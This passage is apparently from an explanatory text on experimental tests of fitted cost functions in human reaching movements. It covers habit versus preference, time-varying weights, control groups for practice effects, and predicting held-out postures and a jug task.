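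The experimenter can also change the starting basin between reaches by guiding the person past on the left for a few trials and then letting them choose. A person who prefers the right should go back to it, while a person with a habit may stay on the left, as in the wrist experiment. Repeating the test after a break or on another day helps because the effect of the latest trials has worn off by then.

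The brace that could distinguish caution from preference near the cup can also be used to test for time-varying weights. If it removes the random error in the two-move example and the person's objective is fixed, they should switch to two equal moves of 4.8 centimetres once they are used to the brace. If their weights vary over time, they should still make moves of 6.1 and 2.9 centimetres. Someone who keeps making unequal moves may mind effort more at the end, or may not have noticed that their hand is steadier. Showing them the scatter in their own movements before the test would make the second explanation less likely.

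The most direct test of a suspected habit is to offer the person a better solution. The experimenter shows them a route with a lower fitted cost, lets them practise it, and then lets them choose which route to take. But people may adopt a route just because they practised it last, so a second group needs to practise a route with a higher fitted cost. If both groups adopt the route they practised, the experiment has measured the effect of recent practice. If only the first group does, the fitted cost probably ranks the routes correctly.

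A refusal is harder to interpret. The person may dislike something about the new route that isn't among the features, such as having to look away from the cup, or may not think a small saving is worth the trouble of changing. Offering a payment can help measure the strength of their reluctance. If a tiny payment makes someone switch for good, they probably didn't strongly prefer the old route.

Finally, a fitted cost function should predict tasks that weren't used to fit it. New trials of the same task are a weak test, because the average of the earlier trials may predict them just as well without any cost function. Leaving out a whole starting posture is a stronger test, because there are no earlier trials from that posture to average. With Berret's data, one could fit the weights to four postures and predict the fifth for people who weren't in the training set. Time-varying weights that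 only fit the peculiarities of certain reaches should predict poorly in this test.

The best new task is one for which the remaining explanations predict different movements. Berret and colleagues followed this principle when they replaced the target point with a bar. For the moving hand, the obvious choice is a task with the jug. After some practice with it, a person who tries to limit only acceleration should take 0.7 seconds, and a person who tries to limit only force should take 1.4. A time of 1.0 second would suggest that the person tries to limit both, with force making up about 21 percent of the combined penalty when the hand is empty.
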